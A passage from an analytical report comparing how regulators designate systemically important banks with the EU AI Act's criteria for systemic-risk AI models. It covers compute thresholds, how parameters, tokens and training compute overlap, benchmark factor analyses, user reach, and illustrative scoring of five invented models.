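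Measuring this danger requires data on many banks at once. Liberty Street Economics (2023), the New York Fed's blog, publishes an index that estimates the share of capital banks would lose through spillovers if they all had to sell assets. The index had risen sharply since early 2022, mostly because banks had become more leveraged. Supervisors can use an index like this to detect risk across the system, but it does not identify banks to designate. They could instead regulate the shared exposure, for example by making every bank deduct unrealised losses from its capital.

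### Whether market-based measures gave more warning

Credit Suisse's share price showed clear signs of trouble. Fortune's *What is happening at Credit Suisse* (2022) reported that in October 2022 the bank's market value was only about a quarter of its tangible book equity of CHF 42.5 billion. Published SRISK figures for that date are not readily available, but the formula shows that the bank must have had a shortfall. With k at 8% and a market value of about CHF 10.6 billion, its SRISK would be positive if its debt exceeded about CHF 122 billion, even if its shares would lose nothing in a market fall, and its debt was several times that amount.

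The price of insuring Credit Suisse's debt had also reached a ten-year high, but market observers still considered the risk of default low, according to S&P Global (2022). A low share price does not always lead to failure either. Deutsche Bank survived, although Fortune described it as the main source of instability in European banking until Credit Suisse took its place.

Acharya and colleagues used SRISK and market data from the end of 2022 to estimate how much equity mid-sized American banks, including SVB, would have left relative to assets if global share prices fell by 40%. They treated 5% as the minimum for a well-capitalised bank. They also calculated how much regulatory capital each bank would have left if it recognised its unrealised losses. The table compares the two results for five of the banks.

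| Bank | Capital after unrealised losses (% of risk-weighted assets) | Equity left in the SRISK stress test (% of assets) | Failed in 2023? |
|---|---|---|---|
| SVB | 0.9 | Below 4 | Yes |
| Signature | 6.6 | Below 4 | Yes |
| First Republic | −4.5 | Modest cushion | Yes |
| Western Alliance | 2.5 | Below 5 | No |
| Zions | 3.4 | Below 5 | No |

Both methods flagged SVB, whose official leverage ratio of 7.96% looked healthy. SRISK also flagged Signature, which looked fairly sound after its unrealised losses were deducted. It gave a weaker warning for First Republic, which had the worst adjusted capital of the three. SVB and Signature stood out most clearly when the economists combined the stress test with each bank's share of uninsured deposits. They published this analysis in July 2023, knowing which banks had failed and that uninsured depositors had run. The data existed before the failures,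 but it is less clear whether anyone would have chosen the same combination then.

Even a good warning that SVB might fail would not have measured the damage its failure would cause. SRISK cannot exceed 8% of a bank's debt when k is 8%, so SVB's could have been at most about $16 billion, even if its shares had been worthless. Total SRISK for the banking system was $457 billion in February 2023, so SVB's share could have been at most about 3.5%. SVB would still have looked like a minor bank in a ranking by SRISK. ΔCoVaR is more directly relevant to impact, but published values are not readily available for either SVB or Credit Suisse in the months before they failed.

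## The EU's criteria for designating AI models and their links to training compute

The closest counterpart to the G-SIB list in AI regulation is the European Union AI Act's category of general-purpose AI models with systemic risk. General-purpose models, such as those behind chatbots, are models that can do a wide range of tasks competently. The provider of a model in this category must evaluate it, reduce its systemic risks, report serious incidents and protect it against cyberattacks. The Act has no equivalent of the surcharge buckets, so a model is either in the category or outside it.

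An annex to the Act lists seven criteria for designating models, which are the obvious inputs for a score like the one used for banks. However, the product of two of the criteria largely determines a third, training compute.

### How a model enters the category

The EU AI Act classifies a general-purpose AI model as having systemic risk if it has "high-impact capabilities", defined as capabilities that match or exceed those of the most advanced models. The European Commission can also classify a model this way if it decides that the model's capabilities or impact are equivalent, either on its own initiative or after an alert from a scientific panel. Under *Article 51* (AI Act Service Desk), a model is presumed to have high-impact capabilities if its training took more than 10²⁵ floating-point operations (FLOP). A provider can contest the classification by showing that the model's capabilities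 do not present a systemic risk, according to Technology's Legal Edge's *European Commission publishes guidelines on obligations for general purpose AI models* (2025).

*Training Compute Thresholds* (Heim and Koessler, 2024) defends this kind of threshold mainly on practical grounds. Training compute correlates with capabilities and risks, outsiders can verify it, and developers can estimate it early, whereas they can't run benchmarks until there is a model to test.

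The EU defines high-impact capabilities relative to the best models available, but its compute threshold is fixed at 10²⁵ FLOP, so the two diverge as training runs grow. American G-SIB scores, which use fixed coefficients, diverge from Basel scores, which use shares, in the same way when banks grow. The compute used for notable models grew four- to five-fold a year between 2018 and 2024, according to *Training Compute Thresholds* (Erben, Negele and colleagues, 2025). If the largest training run uses 10²⁵ FLOP and that figure then grows 4.5-fold a year, the threshold will be a tenth of the largest run after about eighteen months and around 1% after three years.

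Erben and colleagues wrote their study for the Joint Research Centre, the Commission's science service, but the study does not represent the Commission's position. They recommend raising the threshold to 10²⁶ FLOP so that regulators can concentrate on the ten to twenty most advanced models. Their projections of how many models would exceed 10²⁵ FLOP, for three dates between August 2025 and August 2026, ranged from 25 to about 2,000. That range is too wide for planning, but even its lower end is more models than they think regulators should concentrate on.

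The Act requires the Commission to update the threshold when technology makes this necessary. More efficient training methods let developers reach a given capability with less compute, which is a reason to lower the threshold, while the growing number of models above it is a reason to raise it. The threshold is still 10²⁵ in the consolidated text of 27 July 2026, which includes the changes from the Digital Omnibus on AI (Official Journal of the European Union, *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744*, 2026). The Omnibus did not change Article 51.

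### Seven criteria and no weights

When the Commission considers designating a model by its own decision, it must take account of the criteria in Annex XIII of the Act. In these criteria, parameters are the numbers inside a model that training adjusts, and tokens are the words or pieces of words into which developers divide text. The right-hand column gives the expected link between each criterion and training compute.

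| Criterion | Expected link to training compute |
|---|---|
| Number of parameters | Arithmetic |
| Quality or size of the training data, for example in tokens | Arithmetic for size, none for quality |
| Training compute, or stand-ins such as the cost, duration or energy use of training | The same quantity |
| Types of input and output (modalities), such as text or images | Weak |
| Capabilities, including benchmark results, autonomy and access to tools | Empirical |
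| Reach in the EU market, which the Act presumes to be high at 10,000 registered business users | Commercial |
| Number of registered end-users | Commercial |

Officials weigh up the annex's criteria by judgement. *Recital 111* (AI Act Service Desk), in the Act's preamble, calls for "an overall assessment of the criteria". The annex gives no weights, no cut-off for a total score and no method of combining criteria as different as number of users and type of output. The G-SIB list, by contrast, comes almost entirely from a formula.

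The choice between judgement and a weighted score matters most when a model is unusual in one respect. The AI Act Service Desk, a Commission information service, says in an answer on AI agents that a model's autonomy or use of tools can be decisive for designation. If a score weighted the seven criteria equally, autonomy would be only part of a criterion worth 14% of the total, so it could rarely change the outcome unless the model was already close to the cut-off. The disadvantage of judgement is that a provider cannot calculate in advance whether the Commission will designate its model, whereas a bank can estimate its score from the published totals.

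The Commission's own decisions matter mainly for models below the compute threshold, because the presumption already covers those above it. Hooker, a critic of compute thresholds, argues that small models increasingly outperform larger ones. Erben and colleagues reply that the Commission can still designate a small model if it turns out to be dangerous. But a small model will usually also have few parameters or limited training data. A score that weighted all seven criteria equally would therefore count its small size against it three times, and would work worst for the models that the Commission's power to designate is meant to catch.

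### Why parameters, tokens and compute overlap

During training, a model first processes a token, which takes about two operations per parameter, usually a multiplication and an addition. It then works backwards to calculate how each parameter should change, which takes about four more. For a dense model, in which every parameter takes part in processing every token, this gives

training compute ≈ 6 × parameters × training tokens.

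Training a model with 400 billion parameters on 15 trillion tokens takes 6 × (4 × 10¹¹) × (1.5 × 10¹³) = 3.6 × 10²⁵ FLOP, or 3.6 times the EU's threshold. With the same amount of data, a dense model reaches the threshold at about 111 billion parameters.

The approximation is good. For Llama 3.1 405B, a dense model from Meta, Erben and colleagues compare the formula's result of 3.8 × 10²⁵ with the 4.06 × 10²⁵ from a detailed calculation that allows for the length of the training texts. The formula's result is about 6% too low.

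Someone who reports that a model has many parameters, a large training set and high training compute has therefore reported two facts, not three. Suppose a regulator scores models by averaging the logarithms of the three quantities. The logarithm of compute is the sum of the other two logarithms plus a constant, so

average = (2 × log of compute − log of 6) ÷ 3.

Parameters and tokens have dropped out. Ranking models by this three-indicator score gives exactly the same order as ranking them by compute.

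Parameters, training tokens and training compute would overlap as indicators even if developers didn't give larger models more data. If developers chose the numbers of parameters and tokens independently, and the logarithms of both varied equally between models, the logarithm of compute would still have a correlation of 0.71 with each. The first principal component of the three logarithms would be identical to that of compute and would capture 67% of their variation. If the logarithms of parameters and tokens had a correlation of 0.8 with each other, the component would capture 93%. Among banks, the overlap between categories depends on which business they choose to do, and a custodian can be an exception, whereas a dense model with many parameters and many training tokens always has high training compute.

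Scoring models by their shares of a sample total, as the Basel formula does, would not exactly reproduce the compute ranking, but the differences would not be useful. For example, nine models with 400 billion parameters each, trained on 15 trillion tokens, and a tenth with 1,200 billion parameters, trained on 5 trillion tokens, would each use 3.6 × 10²⁵ FLOP. Averaging each model's shares of parameters, data and compute gives the nine models 968 points each and the tenth 1,286, only because the tenth has more parameters relative to its data. That imbalance does not suggest that the tenth model is a third more dangerous.

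A regulator could treat the overlap better by putting related indicators in one category before averaging, as the Basel method does. Parameters, data and compute have 43% of the weight if all seven criteria count equally. They have 25% if they form one of four equally weighted categories, alongside capabilities, modalities and reach, which combines two criteria. The regulator could equally well keep compute and drop parameters and data, as the Basel Committee uses total exposures alone to measure size.

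One could argue that compute is still worth recording separately because a provider can measure it without the formula, by multiplying the number of chips, their peak speed, the share of that speed they achieved and the training time. For example, 16,384 chips with a peak speed of 10¹⁵ operations a second, running at 40% of that speed, would perform 3.6 × 10²⁵ operations in about 64 days. In 23 cases where both methods were possible, their estimates differed by a factor of 1.4 on average.

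This helps catch mistakes and false reports, but it mostly adds measurement error rather than new information about the model. It can also decide which side of the threshold a model is on. If the formula gives 8 × 10²⁴ and the chip records give 1.12 × 10²⁵, only the second figure triggers the presumption. Erben and colleagues propose using the geometric mean, which here is about 9.5 × 10²⁴, just under the threshold.

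### Where the formula stops working

Mixture-of-experts models contain many sub-networks but use only a few for each token, so the compute formula has to count only their active parameters. A model with 1 trillion parameters, 50 billion of them active, would need 4.5 × 10²⁴ FLOP to train on 15 trillion tokens. That is less than half the EU's threshold, while a dense model with 1 trillion parameters would need nine times the threshold to train on the same data. The annex lists the number of parameters as a criterion without specifying total or active. If the criterion covers total parameters, it adds information that training compute does not capture, though it is unclear whether inactive parameters make a model more dangerous.

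If a developer builds a model by combining ten existing ones that each took 10²⁵ FLOP to train, its training compute could be counted as the total, 10²⁶ FLOP, or as that of the largest component, 10²⁵ FLOP. Erben and colleagues prefer to count only the largest component, but admit that a developer could use this rule to hide compute.

When a model is trained on synthetic data, meaning data generated by other models, its training compute depends on whether the computation used to generate that data is counted. Suppose a developer trains a 30-billion-parameter model on 5 trillion tokens generated by a 400-billion-parameter model. The training takes 9 × 10²³ FLOP, and generating the text takes another 4 × 10²⁴, at two operations per parameter per token. Recital 111 lists synthetic data generation among the activities that count towards training compute, and including it would raise the smaller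 model's figure more than five-fold. Erben and colleagues would exclude the generation if other developers could reuse the data, partly because an auditor would struggle to establish which model generated a text, though they acknowledge that the recital suggests including it.

Reinforcement learning adds computation that the formula doesn't count. In this kind of training, a model generates attempts at a task and learns from how well they turn out. If a language model writes eight attempts and trains only on the best, it performs about 22 operations per active parameter for each token it learns from, instead of six. The difference was larger for AlphaGo Zero, a program that learned the board game Go by playing against itself. It used about 5.4 × 10¹³ operations to search for each move, about 540 times as many as the 10¹¹ it used to learn from that move.

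This matters more for general-purpose models when more of their training takes this form. DeepSeek, a Chinese company, used roughly 20% of the compute for its R1 reasoning model on training after the initial phase, so applying the formula to the initial phase would still have captured about 80% of the total. Later training could account for a much larger share in newer models, but most developers do not publish the figure.

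Finally, a model can use more compute when it answers. A model with 100 billion active parameters performs about 10¹⁴ operations to write 500 tokens and 10¹⁶ to write 50,000 tokens of reasoning. The longer reasoning may produce a much better answer, but the compute it uses doesn't count towards the threshold. Erben and colleagues consider this reasonable because the extra computation takes place downstream, after the developer has trained the model. That fairly describes who controls the computation, but it means that two models with the same training compute can differ in what they can do for a user who pays for longer reasoning.

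These complications reduce the double counting, but largely by making training compute harder to define. They are not a reason to expect parameters and tokens to capture what training compute misses. For example, neither measures reasoning at the time of use.

### Capabilities and modalities

The link between training compute and capabilities is empirical, since no formula determines how well a model trained with a given amount of compute will perform. Models trained with more compute generally do better on average across many tasks, but compute predicts results on individual tasks poorly. However strong the link is, benchmark scores are measured separately rather than calculated from the compute figure.

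The European Commission (2025) released six studies in October 2025 to help put the Act into practice. *A Proposal to Identify High Impact Capabilities of General-Purpose AI Models*, part of the *Collection of External Scientific Studies on General-Purpose AI Models*, comes closest to a score. It would combine several benchmarks, including tests of general knowledge, science, mathematics and programming, into a weighted measure. Principal component analysis would supply the weights, and the regulator would set the threshold by choosing a reference model.

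This score would cover only one of the seven criteria. As with the banks, principal component analysis gives more weight to results that move together across models, so the score would measure general ability well and unusual strengths badly. It would understate a model that was mediocre at most tasks but excellent at designing proteins, much as it understates a custodian bank. A regulator worried about such models would have to test for the specific ability and treat it as sufficient for designation on its own.

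Modalities have the weakest link to compute. A developer can train a small model on images or a very large one on text alone. When a developer trains separate models for text and images and fuses them, the compute used for each is added together, but the total is a poor measure of how much compute either modality needs. Modalities are also categories rather than amounts, so a regulator could not calculate a model's share of a sample total as the Basel Committee does for payments or derivatives. It would first have to decide how many points to give an image generator compared with a model that handles biological sequences.

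### Reach among businesses and the public

A model's reach, meaning how many people use it, is the most promising source of information that training compute does not capture. Röttger, Hovy and colleagues (2025) argue in *General-Purpose AI Model Reach as a Criterion for Systemic Risk* that the risks from wide reach are largely independent of whether a model is at the technological frontier. Their main concern is bias. A model that slants its answers on a political question has little effect on one person, but it could shift public opinion if millions of people use it. They consider these risks less severe than those of the most capable models but almost certainly present already.

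Companies with many customers tend to have the money for large training runs, so customer numbers and training compute are expected to rise together. For individual models, however, the relationship could be much weaker or even negative. Generating a token takes about two operations per active parameter, so a model with 30 billion active parameters needs roughly a tenth of the compute per token that one with 300 billion does. A provider with a large free service therefore has good reason to give most users the smaller model.

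The annex's figure of 10,000 business users may be a poor measure of reach, because it counts businesses that a provider has made the model available to, whether or not they use it. A company with 10,000 business customers in the EU could meet the test on the day it releases any new model, however minor. Röttger and colleagues instead define reach as the number of people who interact directly with a model. They propose that providers report each month how many users send the model more than a minimum number of requests, and suggest that reach might count as a risk factor only when millions of people are affected.

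Counting a model's users is harder than counting a bank's assets. If a company builds an app on another provider's model and two million people use the app, the model's provider may see only one customer, so the regulator would also need a report from the app company. Surveys would not help much, because people often don't know which model is behind the chatbot they use. Röttger and colleagues consider reports from providers workable, but leave open whether the AI Act allows the regulator to require them.

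Even a perfect count of users would not measure how hard a model is to replace. Of two models with a million users each, one that runs hospital systems may be much harder to replace than one that drafts emails. Röttger and colleagues note that reach could also mean use in critical settings, but they do not study it. None of the seven criteria directly covers substitutability, the category that keeps State Street and BNY on the G-SIB list.

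### Revenue tests in California and New York

California and New York use simpler criteria than the EU. California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (2025) applies to developers of models trained with more than 10²⁶ FLOP, and imposes its strictest requirements only on those whose annual revenue, including that of affiliates, exceeds $500 million. New York's RAISE Act, as amended, also combines a compute threshold with a revenue test.

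Revenue describes the company rather than the model, but it is related to compute. Erben and colleagues cite an estimate that 10²⁵ FLOP of training costs about $7 million. If cost rises in proportion, 10²⁶ FLOP would cost about $70 million. Few companies can spend that much on one training run without large revenues or substantial funding from investors. The revenue test mostly separates companies with large revenues from those that rely on investors, and exempts the investor-funded companies from the heaviest duties.

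The laws also combine their tests differently from a score. In California, a developer faces the heaviest duties only if it meets both the compute and revenue tests. A start-up with a model of 2 × 10²⁶ FLOP and revenue of $100 million avoids those duties, as does a company with revenue of $50 billion whose largest model took 5 × 10²⁵ FLOP. In the EU, a model can qualify through either high-impact capabilities or a Commission decision. Wide reach can therefore help bring a model into the category, but a model with the most advanced capabilities stays in it even if its reach is low. In a weighted average, a very high value on one indicator can make up for a low value on another, so the company with $50 billion of revenue might be designated for its revenue alone.

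## Whether an AI score would collapse into a measure of training compute

No official score for AI models exists, so nobody can test one as economists have tested the G-SIB score. But researchers have studied its likely ingredients, so the three tests that gave different answers for bank size can be roughly repeated. The tests check whether compute predicts the other indicators, how much each indicator contributes to the differences between models, and whether compute alone would designate the same models. Parameters and training data can add little information beyond training compute, because their product largely determines it. Whether capabilities and reach add more is still an open question.

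### How closely benchmarks agree with one another

A regulator would probably measure capabilities with benchmarks, which are fixed sets of tasks with a scoring rule. A model that does well on one benchmark usually does well on others, and two studies measured this overlap with principal components. *Observational Scaling Laws and the Predictability of Language Model Performance* (Ruan, Maddison and Hashimoto, 2024) used eight benchmarks and 77 base models, which are trained to continue text but not yet to follow instructions. The first component was roughly an average of all eight benchmarks, and the first three components captured about 97% of the variation. *Safetywashing* (Ren, Basart and colleagues, 2024) used twelve benchmarks and analysed base models separately from chat models, which are further trained to answer users.

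More recent work covers more models or newer ones. *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (Kearns, 2026) analysed 19 reasoning tasks from a public leaderboard of open models. *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* (Krakauer, 2026) collected published scores for models from the main developers. *One Capability or Many?* (Zhu, 2026) and *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* (2026) both used data from Artificial Analysis, an independent leaderboard. *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness*, by the research organisation Epoch AI, used a broader mix that included tests of video, computer use and games.

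| Study | Models | Benchmarks or tasks | Variation captured by the first component or factor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ruan and colleagues | 77 base models | 8 | Nearly 80% |
| Ren and colleagues | 27 base models | 12 | 78% |
| Ren and colleagues | 26 chat models | 12 | 71% |
| Kearns | 4,395 | 19 | 72% of the variation that the tasks share |
| *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* | 156 | 10 | 75% |
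| Krakauer | 19 | 5 | 90% |
| Zhu | 96 | 12 | 79% |
| Epoch AI | Those with at least 8 scores | Only those created since 2023 | About 50% |

Most of these figures are close to the 75% for the five categories of the G-SIB score. But the 75% measures overlap between categories, whereas all these benchmarks would belong to one category, capabilities. The overlap therefore suggests that a regulator would gain little by averaging twenty benchmarks instead of five, but it does not show that capabilities duplicate compute or reach.

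The figures also depend on which models are in the sample. Epoch AI found a median rank correlation of 0.73 between benchmarks, but warns that a wide range of release dates raises such correlations. Almost any test will rank a model from 2019 below one from 2025, so scores on two tests that both include such models will correlate even if the tests measure different skills. When Zhu removed the effect of release date from every benchmark, the first factor's share of the common variation fell from 74.5% to 59.6%. The size of this fall is uncertain because the sample has only 96 model configurations, and the 95% interval runs from a 33-point fall to a 5-point rise.

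Krakauer reports a larger change over time. On four benchmarks, the first component captured 92% of the variation among eight models from 2023 and early 2024, but 64% among four models released after September 2024, when developers began to sell models specialised in reasoning. With four models and four benchmarks, even unrelated scores would often produce a first component that large, so this is very weak evidence that capabilities have become more diverse.

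*A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho, Denain and colleagues, 2025) puts 179 models on a single scale using 38 benchmarks. The method assumes that one number can describe a model's capability, so it cannot prove this, but it does show how well one number fits the scores. On benchmarks with more than 40 results, that number explained 81% of the variation in scores on average. Some of the errors differed by developer. Anthropic's Claude models did better than predicted on a coding benchmark and worse on one that uses images, while Google's Gemini models did the reverse.

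Epoch AI found the same pattern in its second component, which it named "Claudiness". Models that score high on it are good at carrying out long tasks with software but weaker at vision and mathematics. The component was only borderline significant, but it bears on why benchmark scores correlate. They may correlate because a single underlying ability improves everything, or because the abilities are separate and developers pay to improve all of them to satisfy customers. Benchmark scores look much the same in both cases, but the difference matters to a regulator. If the correlation comes from developers investing in everything, a company that invests in only one dangerous skill can build a model whose average score is a poor measure of that skill.

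### How well compute predicts capability

Benchmark scores could all correlate with one another for reasons that have little to do with compute, such as developers using similar data or everyone's methods improving over time. To show that capability collapses into compute, one has to compare the factor common to the benchmarks with compute.

The strongest evidence that an AI score would collapse into a measure of training compute comes from Ren and colleagues. Among their base models, the rank correlation between the first component and training compute was 0.965, higher than any correlation between a bank category and the G-SIB score. Compute also predicted some qualities that people would not normally call capabilities. Its rank correlation was 0.80 with scores on MT-Bench, which tests whether a chat model's answers suit human preferences.

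These models ranged from very small ones to ones with more than a hundred times as many parameters, and the size of that range matters a great deal. Suppose that a model's capability depends on the logarithm of its compute plus the logarithm of its efficiency, meaning how much capability its developer gets from each unit of compute. Suppose also that the two are unrelated and that efficiency typically varies by a factor of 3 between models (one standard deviation). The correlation between capability and the logarithm of compute is then

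spread of log compute ÷ √(spread of log compute² + spread of log efficiency²).

If compute typically varies by a factor of 10, the correlation is 2.30 ÷ √(2.30² + 1.10²) = 0.90. If it varies only by a factor of 2, as it might among models near a regulatory threshold, the correlation is 0.69 ÷ √(0.69² + 1.10²) = 0.53. Compute can therefore separate a laptop-sized model from a frontier model almost perfectly but still rank the leading models poorly. Similarly, bank size predicted ΔCoVaR across a wide range of American firms but hardly at all among the world's largest banks.

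Ruan and colleagues show that efficiency does vary. Among models in the same family, which share a developer and a training recipe but differ in size, the logarithm of compute explained more than 90% of the variation in the first component. But no single line fitted all 21 families, because some got much more capability than others from the same compute. Compute therefore predicted larger models' performance on new tasks considerably less well than the components did.

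Economists have asked whether a bank's size adds anything once the other indicators are known. For AI models, the similar question is whether a capability indicator adds anything to training compute. Ruan and colleagues convert each model's capability into the compute that a model from Meta's Llama 2 family would have needed to match it. If a model took 10²⁴ FLOP to train but performs like a Llama 2 model trained with 10²⁵, a regulator that looked only at compute would underestimate its capability, measured in equivalent compute, by a factor of ten. A capability indicator would add information about this gap between actual and equivalent compute.

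Kearns nevertheless concludes that the dominant factor in benchmark results is best explained as a proxy for model size. The thesis uses the number of parameters instead of compute, and a logistic curve in that number explained 47% of the variation in the factor. But most of the overlap between tasks remained after Kearns removed the effect of parameters from every task. The average rank correlation between tasks fell from 0.64 to 0.48, and the largest component shrank by about a fifth.

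Kearns also argues that the dominant factor reflects model size, because it disappears from a statistical model that includes parameter count, leaving two large factors that capture 41% and 36% of the shared variation. But that statistical model also transforms the scores to allow for guessing and ceilings. A version with the same transformation but without parameter count gave almost identical figures, 41% and 37%. The transformation seems to have split the dominant factor, so the split is not evidence that the factor was size.

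Parameter count is also an imperfect proxy for compute, which depends equally on the amount of training data. In Ren and colleagues' results, Llama 3 8B scores higher on capability than Falcon 40B, which has five times as many parameters. The 47% may therefore understate how much compute would have explained.

Zhu tested compute more directly, on the 58 models with an available figure. Removing the effect of release date reduced the first factor's share by 16.5 percentage points, but removing the effects of both date and compute reduced it by only 9.3. Zhu suggests that the two predictors divide their shared influence because later models are also larger. That can't be the full explanation, since adding a predictor never leaves more variation unexplained. But the share is a ratio, so it can rise if adding compute removes a larger fraction of the other factors' variation than of the first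 factor's. With so few models, the difference between 16.5 and 9.3 may also be chance. The result neither supports nor refutes the claim that the common factor is compute.

Two of these studies also compared how well different measures predicted held-out benchmarks, the closest equivalent to testing whether size predicts a bank's score. In Zhu's data, release timing and scale together explained 46% of the variation in four benchmarks of economically useful work. A plain average of each model's other benchmark results explained 77%, and a three-factor version explained 81%. In Kearns's data, the average squared error on held-out tasks was 3.6 using parameter count alone and 1.5 using components of the other tasks. If a regulator had to replace all its capability tests with one number, a benchmark average would be a better choice than compute, much as interconnectedness would replace the G-SIB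 score better than size would.

### Why equal compute can produce unequal models

The estimates of Ho and colleagues show how far efficiency can pull capability away from compute. They describe the relationship as

capability = k × log of training compute + b,

where k is the gain from more compute and b is the quality of the training method. They estimated k from three families of Llama models and got an average of 0.168. Among leading models, b rose by 0.297 a year. Dividing the second number by the first gives 1.77, and since they use natural logarithms, the compute needed for a given capability falls by a factor of e^1.77, or about 6, each year.

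At that rate, a capability that takes 10²⁵ FLOP today would take about 1.7 × 10²⁴ next year and 2.8 × 10²³ the year after. But the rate is very uncertain. The annual factor is 4, 5 or 20 depending on which Llama family k is taken from, and the full range runs from 1 to 50. A factor of 1 would mean that efficiency doesn't improve at all, and a factor of 50 would leave a fixed compute threshold badly out of date within months.

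If every developer adopted each improvement in training methods immediately, compute would still correctly rank the models released in any given year. The ranking can be wrong when developers differ in efficiency or when old and new models are on the market together. At a sixfold annual gain in efficiency, two years of progress amount to a 36-fold gain, so a new model trained with 5 × 10²⁴ FLOP would outperform a two-year-old model trained with ten times as much.

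Ranking OpenAI's GPT-4.5 and GPT-5 by training compute would probably put them in the wrong order. Epoch AI has estimated that GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5, although OpenAI has not published either figure. On the scale of Ho and colleagues, GPT-5 at its highest reasoning setting scores 2.65 and GPT-4.5 scores 2.09. With k at 0.168, a developer who relied on compute alone would need about 28 times as much to close that gap. The other estimates of k give multiples from 16 to roughly 100.

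Part of GPT-5's lead comes from reasoning at the time of use, which takes compute that training figures leave out. Ho and colleagues note that every model that advanced the frontier after October 2024 was a reasoning model. In Zhu's data, a model appears more than once if Artificial Analysis tested it at several reasoning settings. Those entries have the same training compute, so training compute cannot explain any difference between their scores. A regulator would have to decide which setting counts. Epoch AI uses the best result, which makes sense for measuring what a model could do but may overstate what most users get.

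Distillation also weakens the link. A developer distills a model by training a small model on the outputs of a larger one, so the small model gains abilities that took much more compute to create. Ho and colleagues left distilled models out of their efficiency estimates because that hidden compute would have distorted the relationship. Their choice is sensible for studying training methods, but a regulator also has to classify distilled models, for which the relationship is likely to be looser than the published estimates suggest.

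These exceptions are hard to count because compute data are poorest for the models that matter most. The discussion under Epoch AI's *Introducing the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI)* mentions that compute figures are much scarcer for closed models, especially recent ones. Public estimates for the closed frontier models of 2026 are not readily available. The high correlations therefore come largely from older, open models. Outside the companies, only a regulator with the power to demand compute figures could check whether the correlations hold at today's frontier.

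### How much the missing data on reach matter

Data linking each model's user numbers to its training compute are not readily available. Companies usually announce how many people use a product, which may run on several models at once. Without such data, nobody can tell whether the correlation between user numbers and training compute is affected more by large companies' greater resources or by their use of smaller models for most users.

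A score's overall correlation with compute depends surprisingly little on the assumptions about reach. Suppose a score puts compute, capability and reach on the same scale and weights them equally, and that compute and capability have a correlation of 0.9. The table shows the results under different assumptions.

| Correlation of reach with both compute and capability | Correlation of the score with compute |
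|---|---|
| −0.3 | 0.84 |
| 0 | 0.87 |
| 0.5 | 0.92 |

If reach is uncorrelated with compute and capability, the score's correlation with compute is 1.9 ÷ √4.8 = 0.87, which happens to equal the correlation between size and the G-SIB score. It is this high because compute and capability are near-duplicates and together outweigh reach. The designer has some control over whether the score collapses into a measure of compute. Putting compute and capability into one category with half the weight, and giving reach the other half, would lower the correlation to 0.68.

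Even with a correlation of 0.87, the score and compute could produce different lists. If a regulator designated the top 10 of 50 models by score, and the values followed a joint normal distribution, compute alone would identify about seven of the ten. With the two-category version, it would identify five or six, compared with two by chance. Most of the models it missed would have many users relative to their compute.

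### An invented score for five models

The calculation above assumes that the designer has put the indicators on a common scale. The scaling method can matter more than the weights. The example below uses five invented models, with capability on a scale similar to Epoch AI's index. The first score uses the Basel method of averaging shares.

| Model | Compute (10²⁵ FLOP) | Capability | Users (millions) | Compute share | Capability share | User share | Score |
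|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 50 | 160 | 100 | 6,452 | 2,119 | 707 | 3,093 |
| B | 20 | 155 | 1,000 | 2,581 | 2,053 | 7,067 | 3,900 |
| C | 5 | 150 | 10 | 645 | 1,987 | 71 | 901 |
| D | 2 | 150 | 300 | 258 | 1,987 | 2,120 | 1,455 |
| E | 0.5 | 140 | 5 | 65 | 1,854 | 35 | 651 |

Model A has 50 of the 77.5 units of compute, so its share is 10,000 × 50 ÷ 77.5 = 6,452. Its score is (6,452 + 2,119 + 707) ÷ 3 = 3,093. Model B scores (2,581 + 2,053 + 7,067) ÷ 3 = 3,900 and ranks first because it has 71% of the users.

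Capability has a third of the weight but almost no influence on the score. The best and worst models differ by only 265 points in capability share, which adds 88 points to the difference between their scores. The same comparison for users gives 2,344 points. Users account for 53% of the variance in the score, compute for 45% and capability for 2%, by the same method used for the bank categories. Dropping capability would leave the five models in the same order.

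The cause is that a capability index has no natural zero, so the percentage difference between two models' scores is arbitrary. Epoch AI set its scale by giving Claude 3.5 Sonnet a score of 130 and GPT-5 a score of 150, so GPT-5 scores 15% higher. On the scale that Ho and colleagues use, where zero is the difficulty of one particular benchmark, GPT-5 scores 35% higher than the October 2024 version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet. If the designer subtracted 130 from every capability value in the example, the differences in points between models would not change, but capability's contribution to the variance would rise from 2% to 12%. Bank indicators don't have this problem, since zero euros of derivatives means no derivatives.

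The second score avoids it by standardising each indicator. For compute and users, the designer first takes logarithms, so that each tenfold increase counts the same.

| Model | Compute | Capability | Users | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1.35 | 1.36 | 0.19 | 0.97 |
| B | 0.79 | 0.60 | 1.34 | 0.91 |
| C | −0.06 | −0.15 | −0.96 | −0.39 |
| D | −0.62 | −0.15 | 0.74 | −0.01 |
| E | −1.47 | −1.66 | −1.31 | −1.48 |

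The base-10 logarithm of model A's compute, 50, is 1.70. The logarithms for the five models have an average of 0.74 and a standard deviation of 0.71, so model A's standardized compute is (1.70 − 0.74) ÷ 0.71 = 1.35. Its score is (1.35 + 1.36 + 0.19) ÷ 3 = 0.97, and model B's is (0.79 + 0.60 + 1.34) ÷ 3 = 0.91. Model A now narrowly ranks first.

Standardising without the logarithms would have left model B ahead, by 0.92 to 0.91. The logarithms change the winner because they count model B's lead of 900 million users as a single tenfold step. Each indicator now contributes about a third of the variance: 34% for compute, 36% for capability and 30% for users.

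Both versions give the indicators equal nominal weights, so the scaling alone determines which indicator dominates. It also determines how closely the score tracks compute. The first score has a correlation of 0.72 with compute. The second has a correlation of 0.93 with the logarithm of compute, because capability, which follows compute closely in this example, now has some influence. A designer who corrected the scale to give capability its proper weight would therefore bring the score closer to a measure of compute.

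Statistics cannot settle which version is better, because the answer depends on the type of harm. If a model gives biased advice, a billion users may mean ten times as much harm as 100 million, so taking the logarithm of users would understate the difference. If the concern is that someone could misuse the model to build a weapon, one skilled user may be enough, and even the logarithm may give the number of users too much weight. Bank activities can at least be measured in a common unit, the bank's share of a market.

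The two versions of the score differ less in which models they would designate. A regulator choosing two models would pick A and B using either score or compute alone. If it chose three, it would add D using either score, but C using compute alone. C and D are equally capable, and C took two and a half times as much compute to train, but D has thirty times as many users.

### Whether the exceptions justify more indicators

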